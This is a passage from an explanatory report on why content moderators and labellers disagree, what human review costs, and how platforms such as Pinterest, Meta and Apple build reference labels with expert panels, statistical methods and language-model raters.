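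Alipour and colleagues also looked at 11,587 pairs of contradictory decisions, each made by two different moderators. On average, the moderator who reversed the first decision had served 51 days longer. The researchers take this as a sign that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. However, 51 days is a small difference among moderators who may serve for years, and the researchers treat whichever decision came last as correct. A senior moderator may have the last word because of their authority, even if their judgement is no better.

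### How the question is put

A reviewer can decide whether a post breaks a rule by checking whether it has each feature that the rule prohibits, or by reading the rule and judging directly whether the post breaks it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two methods give different answers, though they ought to give the same one.

The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a policy on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The meal policy, for example, prohibited high sugar content. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 crowd workers labelled every item under each of two conditions.

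In the *descriptive* condition, the workers did not see the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker marked any of them. In the *normative* condition, the workers read the code, said whether the item violated it and then selected the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes:

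| Code | Average gap between conditions, in either direction | Average excess of violations in the descriptive condition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clothing | about 10 points | less than 8 points |
| Forum comments | about 10 points | less than 8 points |
| Meals | about 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs | about 20 points | 15 to 20 points |

A gap of 10 points means, for example, that 40% of workers called an item a violation in one condition and 30% did in the other. The middle column counts every gap as positive, while in the last column gaps in opposite directions cancel out. *Study*, Zewe's MIT news article about the research, gives a range of 8 to 20 points for the measure in the middle column.

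Part of the excess may come from the way the researchers combined the answers. A worker in the descriptive condition had three chances to produce a violation. If they wrongly marked each feature 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of innocent items would count as violations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because workers in the descriptive condition also marked 11 of the 12 individual features as present more often.

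Lack of context doesn't explain the gap either. In a third condition, the researchers told workers what the questions were for, such as deciding whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, but did not show them the code. Their answers still differed from those in the normative condition. For forum comments, the share of items with a statistically significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistaken accusation could harm someone, but they did not test this explanation.

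Of the four codes, the one for forum comments is closest to content moderation, and its gap was among the smallest. The workers were also untrained, and the codes were much simpler than a platform's policy. But a gap of a few points matters when violations are rare. Reviewers who treat the policy as a checklist may flag more posts than colleagues who judge the rule as a whole, even if they all understand every clause. If one team fills in a form about a post's features and another answers a question about the rule, a manager could easily mistake the effect of the forms for a difference between the teams.

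Models trained on the labels pick up the same bias. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on descriptive labels wrongly flagged more items than models trained on normative labels. Training on descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels.

In their terms, both of Röttger's questions were descriptive, because neither asked whether a tweet violated a platform's rules. Detailed guidelines can therefore make reviewers agree closely, while the kind of question they are asked makes them all stricter than the policy's writers intended.

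### Raters' backgrounds and beliefs

People also disagree because they have different views about what is harmful. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants then answered questions about their identities and attitudes.

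For the anti-Black posts, attitudes strongly predicted the ratings:

| Characteristic of the rater | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as racist |
|---|---:|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |

Race made less difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. A platform could therefore recruit a racially balanced team whose members mostly share the same views on speech.

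Conservative participants rated the posts with swearing as slightly more offensive than liberals did (correlation 0.17), so they were not more lenient about everything. A manager could not correct for such differences by marking some reviewers as strict and others as lenient, because which group is stricter depends on the post.

A second study collected six ratings for each of 571 posts from a pool of 173 participants, which is closer to how researchers usually build datasets. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the association looked weaker. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

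Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal impressions and gave no definition of toxicity. Their results show how much raters' views differ, but not how much those views would affect labels under a detailed policy. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so raters' views probably affect labels much less among trained reviewers, though the effect may not disappear. In earlier work led by Sap, which Röttger and colleagues cite, targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

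Better guidelines cannot remove all disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that no labelling scheme can fully define a highly subjective concept, such as "political speech", without departing from how people use it in practice. The paper places labelling tasks on a three-level scale of subjectivity. It treats disagreement as noise to resolve in the most objective tasks and as information to preserve in the most subjective ones. A platform may need to do both, because it has to reach one decision about a post but can also tell the policy's authors that reasonable people disagreed.

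### Inferring each rater's rules from their labels

One way to find out why raters disagree is to ask them, but explanations take time to collect, and people often give reasons that did not drive their decisions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study from Apple, tried to work out each rater's rules from their labels alone. They call the result an *Annotator Policy Model*, and build it in four steps:

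1. **List the concepts that might matter.** GPT-4o went through a dataset of conversations with chatbots and listed the words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers merged similar ones, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", and ended up with 483 concepts.
2. **Mark which concepts each text contains.** Software compares the text with every concept and keeps the closest matches, about ten per text. The concepts are meant to be factual, such as the mention of a weapon, and to leave open whether the mention is harmful.
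3. **Fit a simple model to one rater's labels.** The model assumes that a text is safe unless it contains concepts that this rater seems to object to. One version gives each concept a weight and adds them up. Another produces rules such as "unsafe if it contains A and B, or if it contains C".
4. **Compare the models.** If a rule appears in one rater's model but not in another's, it may explain why they disagree.

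The researchers first tested the method on five AI raters. The rule-based models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of each rater's labels on conversations about drugs and weapons, and 74% to 80% on a second dataset. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but only some of these results are that high. The models identified only 47% to 78% of the texts that the raters had labeled unsafe in the first dataset, and 48% to 62% in the second.

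In another test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models correctly showed which copy had which instruction. This is encouraging, but two reviewers who read one clause slightly differently would be much harder to tell apart.

The researchers also tested whether the concepts in the models had influenced the raters. They had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts to which a model attributed the rating, then asked the AI rater to label the new version. The rater often changed its label to "safe", as the model predicted. However, GPT-4o sometimes just added a disclaimer that the text was fictional, and in those cases a changed label is little evidence that the concept had influenced the rater.

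Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using a dataset in which 123 raters had each judged the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. Safety experts had provided reference labels. The researchers compared each person's model with one fitted to the experts' labels, and found three common differences:

- Some people called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, even when the chatbot had responded safely. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot, so the researchers concluded that they had misunderstood the task.
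- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject after a harmful remark and did not challenge it. The experts considered these responses safe, but the researchers thought the instructions were unclear.
- Others objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers considered this another gap in the instructions.

They also fitted models to the majority labels of different demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and a chatbot responded with friendly remarks about nature and Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call the response unsafe, and the model fitted to their labels contained a rule that matched it. The researchers do not claim that age caused the difference.

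The accuracy tests did not cover these individual human raters, and with only 350 conversations per person, some rules may reflect chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the method shows what people disagree about but not why. Someone who flags a conversation because of the user's remarks may have misread the instructions, or may have understood them and believe that a chatbot should never continue such a conversation politely. Their labels would be the same in both cases. The models are best used to suggest questions to ask raters.

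### What labels alone can't show

The same difficulty affects any method that relies only on labels. Suppose one reviewer marks a joke about an ethnic group as a violation and another permits it. The platform's records would look the same whether the second reviewer clicked the wrong button, missed a slang term, took "attack" to exclude jokes or thought the joke harmless.

More labels can help distinguish careless mistakes, which tend to be scattered across different posts, from consistent differences between reviewers, which recur on the same kind of post. But a consistent difference could still come from the policy's wording, the reviewers' knowledge or their values.

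Wording and values are especially hard to separate because they often act together. When a rule leaves a gap, reviewers fill it with their own views, as the people given the short definition seem to have done in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. A clearer rule would have brought them into agreement without changing their beliefs, but whoever wrote it would have had to make a value judgment about which jokes count as attacks. A platform doesn't always need to know which cause came first, because it can make one change at a time and see which gets its reviewers to agree.

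### A diagnostic procedure

The procedure starts with a sample of disputed posts. The platform should leave some of them unchanged for comparison, because reviewers tend to agree more on disputed posts the second time even if nothing has improved. For example, if two reviewers each make random mistakes on 10% of posts, they will disagree on 18% of posts. If they relabel only those disputed posts with the same error rate, they will agree on 82% of them. If they had a training session in between, their manager might wrongly credit the training.

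To find out why reviewers disagree, a platform can have the same reviewers label the posts again under the same conditions about two weeks later, as in the test-retest study by Abercrombie and colleagues. If reviewers change their answers, the platform should check whether the changes are concentrated in particular people, times of day or kinds of post. If they repeat their answers, carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

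**Adding context.** The platform randomly selects half of the posts still in dispute and shows reviewers the surrounding conversation, a translation or an explanation of local slang. It leaves the other half unchanged. If reviewers then agree on 55% of the posts with context and 20% of those without (invented figures), the context probably accounts for the 35-point difference.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen, 2023) tested a similar idea. The method measures whether uncertainty about an item comes from ambiguity or from disagreement between people, then either adds context or has the raters deliberate. For the most uncertain tenth of online comments, it reduced measured ambiguity by 25.7% and measured disagreement by 11.2%. A simulation suggested that treating every item the same way would, on average, reduce one kind of uncertainty but increase the other. The results support choosing a remedy for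 each kind of post, but suggest that much of the uncertainty will remain.

**Reviewers should record which clause they applied**, and the words or image that triggered it, as they label. Willner observed that someone who makes a thousand decisions a day usually can't explain one from the day before. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends storing the relevant guidelines with every label, because otherwise nobody can later tell which rule led to which decision.

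Reviewers may choose a clause to justify a decision they have already made, so their answers need some caution. One check is to edit the post to remove the feature they named, then see whether another group of reviewers with the same reading still flags it. Asking for a clause may also change how people decide, as asking about features did in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, so some reviewers should label the same posts without naming a clause.

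To test whether a clause's wording causes disagreement, a platform can rewrite the clause and measure disagreement again. Policy writers first decide how the disputed posts should be labeled, then revise the clause to match. The platform randomly assigns reviewers the old or new version and has both groups label fresh posts. It needs fresh posts because the writers revised the clause with the old ones in mind, and it needs both groups because reviewers may improve with practice.

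The results point to different remedies:

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers change their own labels, mostly late in shifts or in a few people's work | Fatigue or carelessness | Shorter sessions, quality checks, individual feedback |
| Many reviewers change their labels on the same kind of post | An unclear post or rule | Continue with the tests of context and wording |
| Reviewers agree once they have more context | Missing information | Show the context in the review tool, or send such posts to people with the right knowledge |
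| Reviewers cite an old rule or one that doesn't exist | Outdated or inadequate training | Retrain them and retest soon after each policy update |
| Reviewers cite different clauses and reach different decisions | Overlapping rules or unclear exceptions | State which clause takes priority |
| Reviewers cite the same clause but reach different decisions | An unclear clause, or different readings of the post | Ask what they think the post means, then rewrite the clause if they agree on that |
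| Agreement rises with the new wording, and the labels match the authors' intention | Unclear wording | Adopt the new clause |
| Agreement rises, but the labels don't match the authors' intention | The new clause is clear but says the wrong thing | Revise it again |
| Reviewers understand the new clause but remain divided | Different values, or a concept that resists definition | Have the policy's authors decide, and record the disagreement |

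The last result is the hardest to establish. If the division follows reviewers' political views or attitudes to free speech, values are a likely cause, but people with different backgrounds may also know different slang or have received different training. Interviews can help distinguish these causes. A reviewer who can correctly explain how the policy's authors would apply the clause but objects to the outcome understands the policy and disagrees with it. More training won't change that reviewer's mind. The platform can ask the reviewer to apply the clause anyway, or the policy's authors can reconsider the clause.

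## How fast human review is and what it costs

Every test in that procedure takes reviewers away from the queue. Settling one label takes time from each reviewer who looks at the post and, if they disagree, from experts. Everyone also needs time to train at the start and again when the policy changes.

*Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), defines review time, or handling time, as the time a person takes to look at one item and decide. Companies usually set targets for review time in service-level agreements with their review teams.

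### Time per decision

Most public figures for these targets come from moderators, not from the companies. The lowest figures are in Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*, which relies on former moderators, some of whom have sued YouTube. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed TikTok moderators in Bogotá. Gebrekidan's *Unveiling* (2026), which a trade union supported, draws on interviews with eleven TikTok workers in London. The highest target comes from a study of moderators in India by Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas. They describe it in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), and the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) summarises it.

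| Reviewers | Target | Average time per item | Accuracy target |
|---|---|---:|---|
| YouTube | 100 to 300 items a day | 96 to 288 seconds | 95% to 98% |
| TikTok, Bogotá | 900 videos in seven working hours | 28 seconds | Part of a bonus scheme |
| TikTok, London | 1,000 videos a day, later 172 an hour | 29 seconds, later 21 | Above 90% |
| Moderators in India | About 1,500 items in eight hours | 19 seconds | At least 95% |

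The average times for YouTube and for the earlier London target assume an eight-hour day. These figures are all targets described by small numbers of people, so they don't show how fast reviewers actually work. The moderator in Bogotá once reviewed only 700 videos in a shift and received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance".

An average of 21 seconds per video leaves little time for hard cases. The London moderators had to watch every video to the end, mostly at double speed, and had a minute to check which guideline applied. At that average, a moderator who spends a minute on one video in ten has less than 17 seconds for each of the others.

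TikTok paid these workers £23,000 to £25,000 a year. At 1,000 videos a day and 220 working days a year, that comes to about 11 pence in wages per decision, before the cost of managers, offices, training and repeat reviews.

### What quotas do to decisions

Chatterjee and colleagues watched moderators work over shared screens. On one Indian platform, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four. One moderator therefore skipped posts that needed the longer procedure, such as impersonations, and those posts often stayed up until someone else handled them. Another moderator's supervisor had told her to clear every word the software highlighted, and she did so without considering the context. Over time, moderators reduced long guidelines to a short list of obvious violations they could remember.

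The study was based on interviews and observation, so it can't show how common these shortcuts are, but they could distort agreement figures in either direction. Two reviewers who understand a policy the same way may still disagree if one takes the quicker option, while two who both delete whatever the software highlights will agree without having judged the post.

Accuracy targets should discourage rushing, but they also have side effects. At TikTok in London, quality analysts settle disputed decisions, and a moderator who scores below 90% at least three times in a row can lose their job. One moderator told Gebrekidan that disputed decisions had recently started going automatically into this disciplinary process, where people argued over who was right. Because disagreeing with an analyst is this risky, moderators may learn to predict the analyst's label even when they think the policy says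 something else. A moderator who reviews 1,000 videos a day and just meets a 90% target also makes 100 mistakes a day.

Quotas also discourage rest. Bathroom breaks and wellness sessions lowered the London moderators' "utilisation" scores, so many avoided the sessions. In a survey of 134 current and former moderators in Africa, 55% had scores indicating moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Content Exposure*). The survey did not measure quotas, and the moderators also blamed disturbing content, low pay and expired work permits, so it doesn't show how much the pace of work contributes to distress.

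### Training reviewers and experts

One frontline moderator in London had only two weeks of training, mostly on policy. In the talk that Iyer transcribed, Willner said that people in Airbnb's outsourced safety teams stayed for about nine months on average. Someone who trains for two weeks and leaves after nine months spends about 5% of the job in initial training. The loss of experience is probably a bigger problem, since a team with that turnover always has many members who have seen few hard cases.

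Experts take much longer to train. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, describe how a company obtains its most trusted labels:

1. Policy writers label a few hundred representative posts to set the standard.
2. Policy teams train expert reviewers, which typically takes about two months.
3. The experts then produce a few hundred labels a week.
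4. The labels often go through several rounds of feedback and correction, and each round adds several weeks.

Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold. The number of labels also rises about tenfold, so the average cost per label does not fall.

The paper is unclear about whether the weekly figure refers to one expert or a team. If one expert produces 300 labels a week, a moderator in India is expected to review five times as many items in a single shift, or 25 times the expert's daily rate over a five-day week. Experts probably receive harder posts and have other duties, so this doesn't mean that they take 25 times as long over the same post.

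Liu and colleagues give these figures as rough descriptions, to explain why they wanted to train models with fewer labels. They found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often did as well with a few hundred examples as conventional training did with tens of thousands. Training this way would need far fewer labels, though Meta would still need expert labels to test the trained model.

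### When the policy changes

A policy change makes some of this work obsolete. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues have experts relabel the whole golden set under the new rules, then compare the old and new labels to see which have changed. Every human team and every model must then be scored again. Frontline reviewers also need retraining, and conventional classifiers can't be updated until those reviewers have labelled thousands of posts under the new rule.

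Slow retraining also limits what a policy can contain. Willner thought most people could use at most about five or six pages of rules at the speed moderation requires. He compared policy writing to astrology because writers had to guess how reviewers would react to new wording and could seldom test it first.

A model rater can receive new instructions in seconds, which Tian and colleagues consider one of its main advantages over a global workforce. But experts still have to relabel the golden set before anyone can tell whether the model is applying the new rule correctly.

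### How many labels a rare violation needs

The cost of labels becomes a serious obstacle when a platform wants to know how common a rare violation is. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the platform wants an estimate that is within 0.02 percentage points of it, with 95% confidence. For a simple random sample, the number of labels it needs is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

Here p is the violation rate (0.001) and h is the margin of error (0.0002), so n is about 96,000. The sample has to be this large because only about 96 of its posts will be violations. A count that small can be 20% too high or too low by chance, which is the margin the platform has allowed. Halving the margin would require four times as many labels.

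If three people review every post, the platform needs 288,000 reviews. At an assumed 500 careful reviews a day, that is about 576 reviewer-days. At the London moderators' pay, the wages would be about £63,000 for one estimate of one kind of violation. An expert who labelled 300 posts a week would need more than six years to label the sample once. This work addresses only the error due to chance in which posts are sampled, and errors in the labels need a separate correction.

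The platform can reduce this effort by asking for a third review only when the first two disagree. If they disagree on 4% of posts, the total drops to about 392 reviewer-days, and every post still gets the label that a majority of three reviews would have given it.

It can also use software to sample more of the posts that many people see or that look likely to break a rule, then give those posts less weight in the calculation so that they don't inflate the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Scoring posts for risk increased the share of violations in Pinterest's samples 6 to 11 times. In a simulation with invented data, it made the margin of error about 46% narrower. That reduction would cut the number of labels needed in the example from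 96,000 to about 28,000.

### What Pinterest gained from model labelling

Pinterest used to measure violations monthly or quarterly, with human reviewers. It now does so every day, with a language model labelling the sample. Dobi and colleagues report these changes relative to human review, at what they consider comparable decision quality:

| Measure | Change with model labelling |
|---|---|
| Throughput | About 100 times higher, at over 1 million items a day |
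| Time to obtain labels | About 15 times shorter |
| Operating cost | More than 10 times lower |
| Cost per 1,000 labels | About 95% lower |

The throughput figure implies a human baseline of roughly 10,000 labels a day, which 20 people could produce at 500 each. Pinterest could have raised that baseline by hiring more people, so the cost figures are better evidence of what the model changed than the throughput figure. However, the two cost figures differ. A 95% reduction is equivalent to a 20-fold reduction, which doesn't match the other figure, and the paper does not explain how the two relate.

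In their companion paper, Tian and colleagues report that switching to model labelling cut costs more than 30-fold and made labelling 10 times faster, compared with a majority vote of three human reviewers. If three reviews cost three times as much as one, a model that is 10 times cheaper than a single review is 30 times cheaper than three, so both papers could be describing the same saving. This explanation is likely but not certain, because Dobi and colleagues don't say how many reviews each post received in the "human-only" workflow they compare with the model. It also doesn't explain why Tian and colleagues report a larger cost saving but a smaller gain in speed than Dobi and colleagues do.

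The savings apply to labels that Pinterest uses only for statistics, not to remove posts. Experts still review the model's instructions and label the golden set, and people check a random part of the model's work. It is unclear how much of that labour the cost figures include. Taking a majority vote of three model labels would cost about three times as much as using one, which would reduce a 30-fold saving to about 10-fold.

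### Why second opinions are rare

Human review is expensive, so most posts get only one reviewer, which makes moderation less consistent. Two reviewers who each make independent mistakes on 10% of posts disagree on 18% of posts. If three such reviewers voted on each post, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8% of posts, and two such panels would disagree on about 5.4%. The real improvement would be smaller because reviewers often make the same mistakes on hard posts.

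Few platforms could provide a second opinion on every decision. In 2022, Meta's partner companies had about 15,000 reviewers, and Meta made 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At 1,000 reviews a day each, those reviewers could have given a second opinion on only about 15% of the attempts, even if they had done nothing else.

Meta's cross-check programme covered only selected accounts and posts, yet the Oversight Board found that it had run with a backlog. Decisions about users on the protected lists took more than five days on average, and posts that Meta had already identified as violations stayed up in the meantime. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company later looked for ways to extend cross-check to more users. It also invested further in Dynamic Multi-Review to reduce wrongful removals, while its most specialised reviewers continued to review the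 most sensitive content, such as activism and journalism.

A platform that can afford only a few second opinions would do best to use them on the posts reviewers are most likely to disagree about. But if each post gets only one label, the platform has no record of where reviewers disagree. It has to guess from other signs, such as an appeal or a classifier's uncertainty, or pay for repeat reviews of a random sample to find out.

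## Building reference labels with expert panels

A platform can use repeat reviews to find where its reviewers disagree, but not to determine which of them is right. For that, it can ask a small panel of experts to supply the reference labels for its golden set.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with conditions that no single test can confirm, such as dementia and heart failure. They often ask a panel to decide which patients have the condition, so much of the evidence about panels comes from medicine. The comparison is imperfect because a policy's author can settle what the policy means, but a panel's decision doesn't change whether a patient has a disease.

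### The procedure

1. **Sample the posts.** A random sample represents ordinary traffic but contains few violations, so the platform usually has to add likely violations and known hard cases. It should record how each post was chosen.
2. **Label independently.** At least two experts label every post without seeing each other's labels.
3. **Identify the disagreements.** The experts look again at the posts they labelled differently and correct any slips.
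4. **Settle the rest** by discussion, or refer them to a more senior expert.
5. **Record the decision**, including the clause that decided it, the reason and everyone's original label.
6. **Amend the policy** if it was unclear, then check whether the new wording changes any earlier labels.
7. **Give the set a version number** tied to the version of the policy, and don't alter that version afterwards.

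Suppose a policy bans the sale of weapons, and a user offers a blunt replica sword. Two experts call the post a violation and one calls it permitted. When they discuss it, they notice that the policy doesn't mention replicas, so the policy's author decides that blunt ones are allowed and adds a sentence saying so. The experts then recheck the other replica posts in the set. If they had voted instead, the post would have been labeled a violation, contrary to the author's intention, and frontline reviewers would still have to guess whether replicas are allowed.

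Medical researchers often leave out the records that step 5 requires. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that relied on panels, and only 29 of them explained how the panel handled disagreements.

### Voting, discussion and a final judge

A majority vote is the easiest way to settle a disagreement, since the experts never have to meet. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured what a vote can miss in diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-step scale from photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they all agreed.

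In the final grades, 210 photographs had moderate disease or worse. The majority vote had missed 25 of these, or 11.9%, and had wrongly included 10 of the other 1,603. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs in total, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

When a panel settles a label by vote, it loses whatever the outvoted specialist noticed. In a discussion, that specialist can point to a tiny bleed and ask the others to look again. On a moderation panel, an expert who recognises a slang term can likewise explain it and ask the others to reconsider.

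Some of the 25 cases may not have been oversights. The specialists found that the standard definitions left grey areas and agreed on more precise definitions as they talked, so some grades may have changed because the definitions did. They said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. If a moderation panel refines a policy in this way, frontline reviewers need the refined version before anyone scores them against the panel's labels.

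Krause and colleagues also had no independent test to confirm the final grades. The specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so if all three made the same mistake, the wrong grade counts as correct. The study is good evidence that discussion changes labels in ways that matter, but weaker evidence of how many labels it corrects.

The two standards also gave different results when the researchers gave their model sharper images. Its measured ability to detect mild or worse disease hardly changed against the majority's grades but clearly improved against the grades reached by discussion.

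Having one expert settle disagreements takes less expert time than a discussion, and one person may be more consistent than a changing panel. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, three graders examined each photograph. If they all agreed, their grade stood. Otherwise, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience decided. In content moderation, however, a single judge who misreads a policy clause can mislabel every disputed post under it, with no other expert to catch the mistake.

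### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A platform can also settle disagreements statistically, by giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable. The best-known method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It estimates the raters' error rates and the correct labels together, without needing reference labels:

1. Start with the majority label for every post.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and calculate each rater's recall and false positive rate.
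3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each post is a violation.
4. Recalculate the raters' rates from the new probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, each "violation" label multiplies the odds that the post is a violation by the rater's recall divided by their false positive rate, and each "permitted" label multiplies those odds by (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate).

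Suppose half the posts are violations. On both kinds of post, raters A and B are right 70% of the time and rater C is right 95% of the time. A and B label a post a violation, while C permits it. The odds of a violation are (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95), or about 0.29 to 1, which is a probability of 22%. A majority vote would label the post a violation, but the statistical method would label it permitted.

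The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If A and B misread the same clause, they look reliable because they agree, and C, who read it correctly, looks careless. The calculation also doesn't produce reasons for a label or better wording for the policy. Medical researchers use related methods, known as latent class analysis, to combine imperfect tests. Tian and colleagues considered statistical estimation for Pinterest but chose to have experts decide the reference labels.

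Weighted votes suit large samples, where discussing every disputed post would take too long. For a golden set, discussion is usually worth the experts' time, because the reasons they give can improve the policy as well as the label.

### The mistakes that nobody reviews

All these methods save effort by concentrating on posts that raters labelled differently, so they leave out posts that the raters agreed on but labelled wrongly.

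As in the earlier examples, two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently disagree on 18% of posts and are both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If experts review only the disagreements, they never see that 1%, because two wrong raters always agree when there are only two possible labels. If the experts make mistakes on 5% of the posts they review, another 0.9% of the set ends up with wrong labels. The total is then 1.9%, and experts never reviewed more than half of those wrong labels. Even perfect experts could reduce the total only to 1%.

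A shared misreading makes this much worse. Suppose 4% of posts fall under a clause that both raters misunderstand in the same way, so they label all of those posts wrongly. They make independent mistakes on the rest, and each is still right 90% of the time overall. For 10,000 posts, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent mistakes | One clause misread by both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disagreements sent to experts | 1,800 | 1,125 |
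| Both raters wrong, never reviewed | 100 | 438 |
| Wrong after expert review | 90 | 56 |
| **Wrong labels in the finished set** | **190 (1.9%)** | **494 (4.9%)** |

In the second case, the set contains more than twice as many wrong labels, and nearly nine in ten of them have had no review. Yet the process seems to be going better, because the raters disagree less and the experts have less work.

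The remedy is for experts to also review a random sample of the posts on which raters agreed. In a sample of 400, they should find about 5 wrong labels in the first case and about 20 in the second, most of them under the same clause. A reviewer who makes mistakes on 5% of posts would also wrongly flag about 20, so a second expert should check every post the first one flags. At least one of the two should be an author of the policy, since other experts may have learned the same misreading as the raters.

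### Pinterest's golden set

A golden set also needs enough different kinds of content. For example, a set built only from user reports would contain few of the violations that users rarely report.

Tian and colleagues measure this variety with a model that sorts Pinterest's images into 256 groups by content. Coverage is the share of groups that have at least one post in the golden set, so a set with posts from 192 groups has 75% coverage. A second model estimates from each new candidate's content how likely it is to belong to the existing set. Pinterest gives priority to low-scoring posts because they are least like those the experts have already labelled. The candidates come from several sources, including user reports and the samples Pinterest uses to measure how common violations are.

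This approach uses experts' time well, but high coverage doesn't guarantee a thorough test. One post is enough to cover a group, even if the group contains both violations and permitted posts. Two similar pictures may also need different labels because of their captions. A platform could also count how many posts test each clause and exception.

Pinterest deliberately makes its set differ from live content. Its adult-content set has a good balance of violations and permitted posts, so a rater's precision will be much higher on it than on live content. Tian and colleagues score how far the set's mix of content departs from the live mix, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

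Pinterest doesn't change a version of the set after publishing it. When experts relabel the set after a policy change, a chart shows how many posts moved from "permitted" to "violation" or the other way. Policy writers can use the chart to see what a new rule would do before anyone enforces it.

### Binocular Labeling

Panels find unclear wording by arguing about posts. Chakrabarti and colleagues looked for it with software, using a method they call *Binocular Labeling*. They needed unambiguous policies, with labels to match, to train their CoPE model:

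1. People write a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 applies both versions to the same posts.
3. People review only the posts that received different labels, and decide which label follows the original policy more faithfully.
4. They revise the policy to remove the ambiguity, then repeat the process with a new paraphrase.

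They stop when the two sets of labels reach an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. If each set flags 100 posts and 90 of those posts appear in both, F1 is 0.9, and people have 20 mismatched posts to review.

If a small change of wording changes a label, that part of the policy probably needs attention. The method also saves a lot of work, because people never look at most of the posts. However, the same tool reads both versions of the policy, so it can easily make the same mistake twice, and then nobody reviews the label, just as when two raters share a misreading. The language model may also keep an ambiguity when it paraphrases the policy.

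The policies used to train CoPE didn't have to be sensible, as long as each gave a clear answer. A platform needs policies that are both sensible and clear. It can use Binocular Labeling to find unclear clauses, but it still needs people to check a sample of the matching labels against what the policy's authors intended.

### Letting a model produce the reference label

Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco, go further and propose in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that models should produce the reference labels. They argue that a definition detailed enough to settle the hard cases is too long for a person to keep in mind, so people fall back on intuition, while a model can reread the whole document for every item.

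They call such a document a *constitution*. The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long and includes required elements, exceptions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. AI drafts and revises the text, and people decide what the category should cover. Models from different companies then label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the document and suggests a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

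To compare people with models, Berlin and Swanda gave both the same constitutions and 392 items from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. The table shows how often three raters failed to agree unanimously on whether the user intended harm:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 items | Three models, per 1,000 items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
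| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models were more consistent in every category, but the gap for harassment is only about two items out of 392. The large gap for non-violent crime may come mostly from disagreement about piracy. The constitution counts piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film, and the paper mentions 100 similar cases. The people failed to agree on about 118 items in this category and the models on about 33, so the piracy cases alone could explain the difference. A one-line reminder that piracy counts as a crime might have removed much of it.

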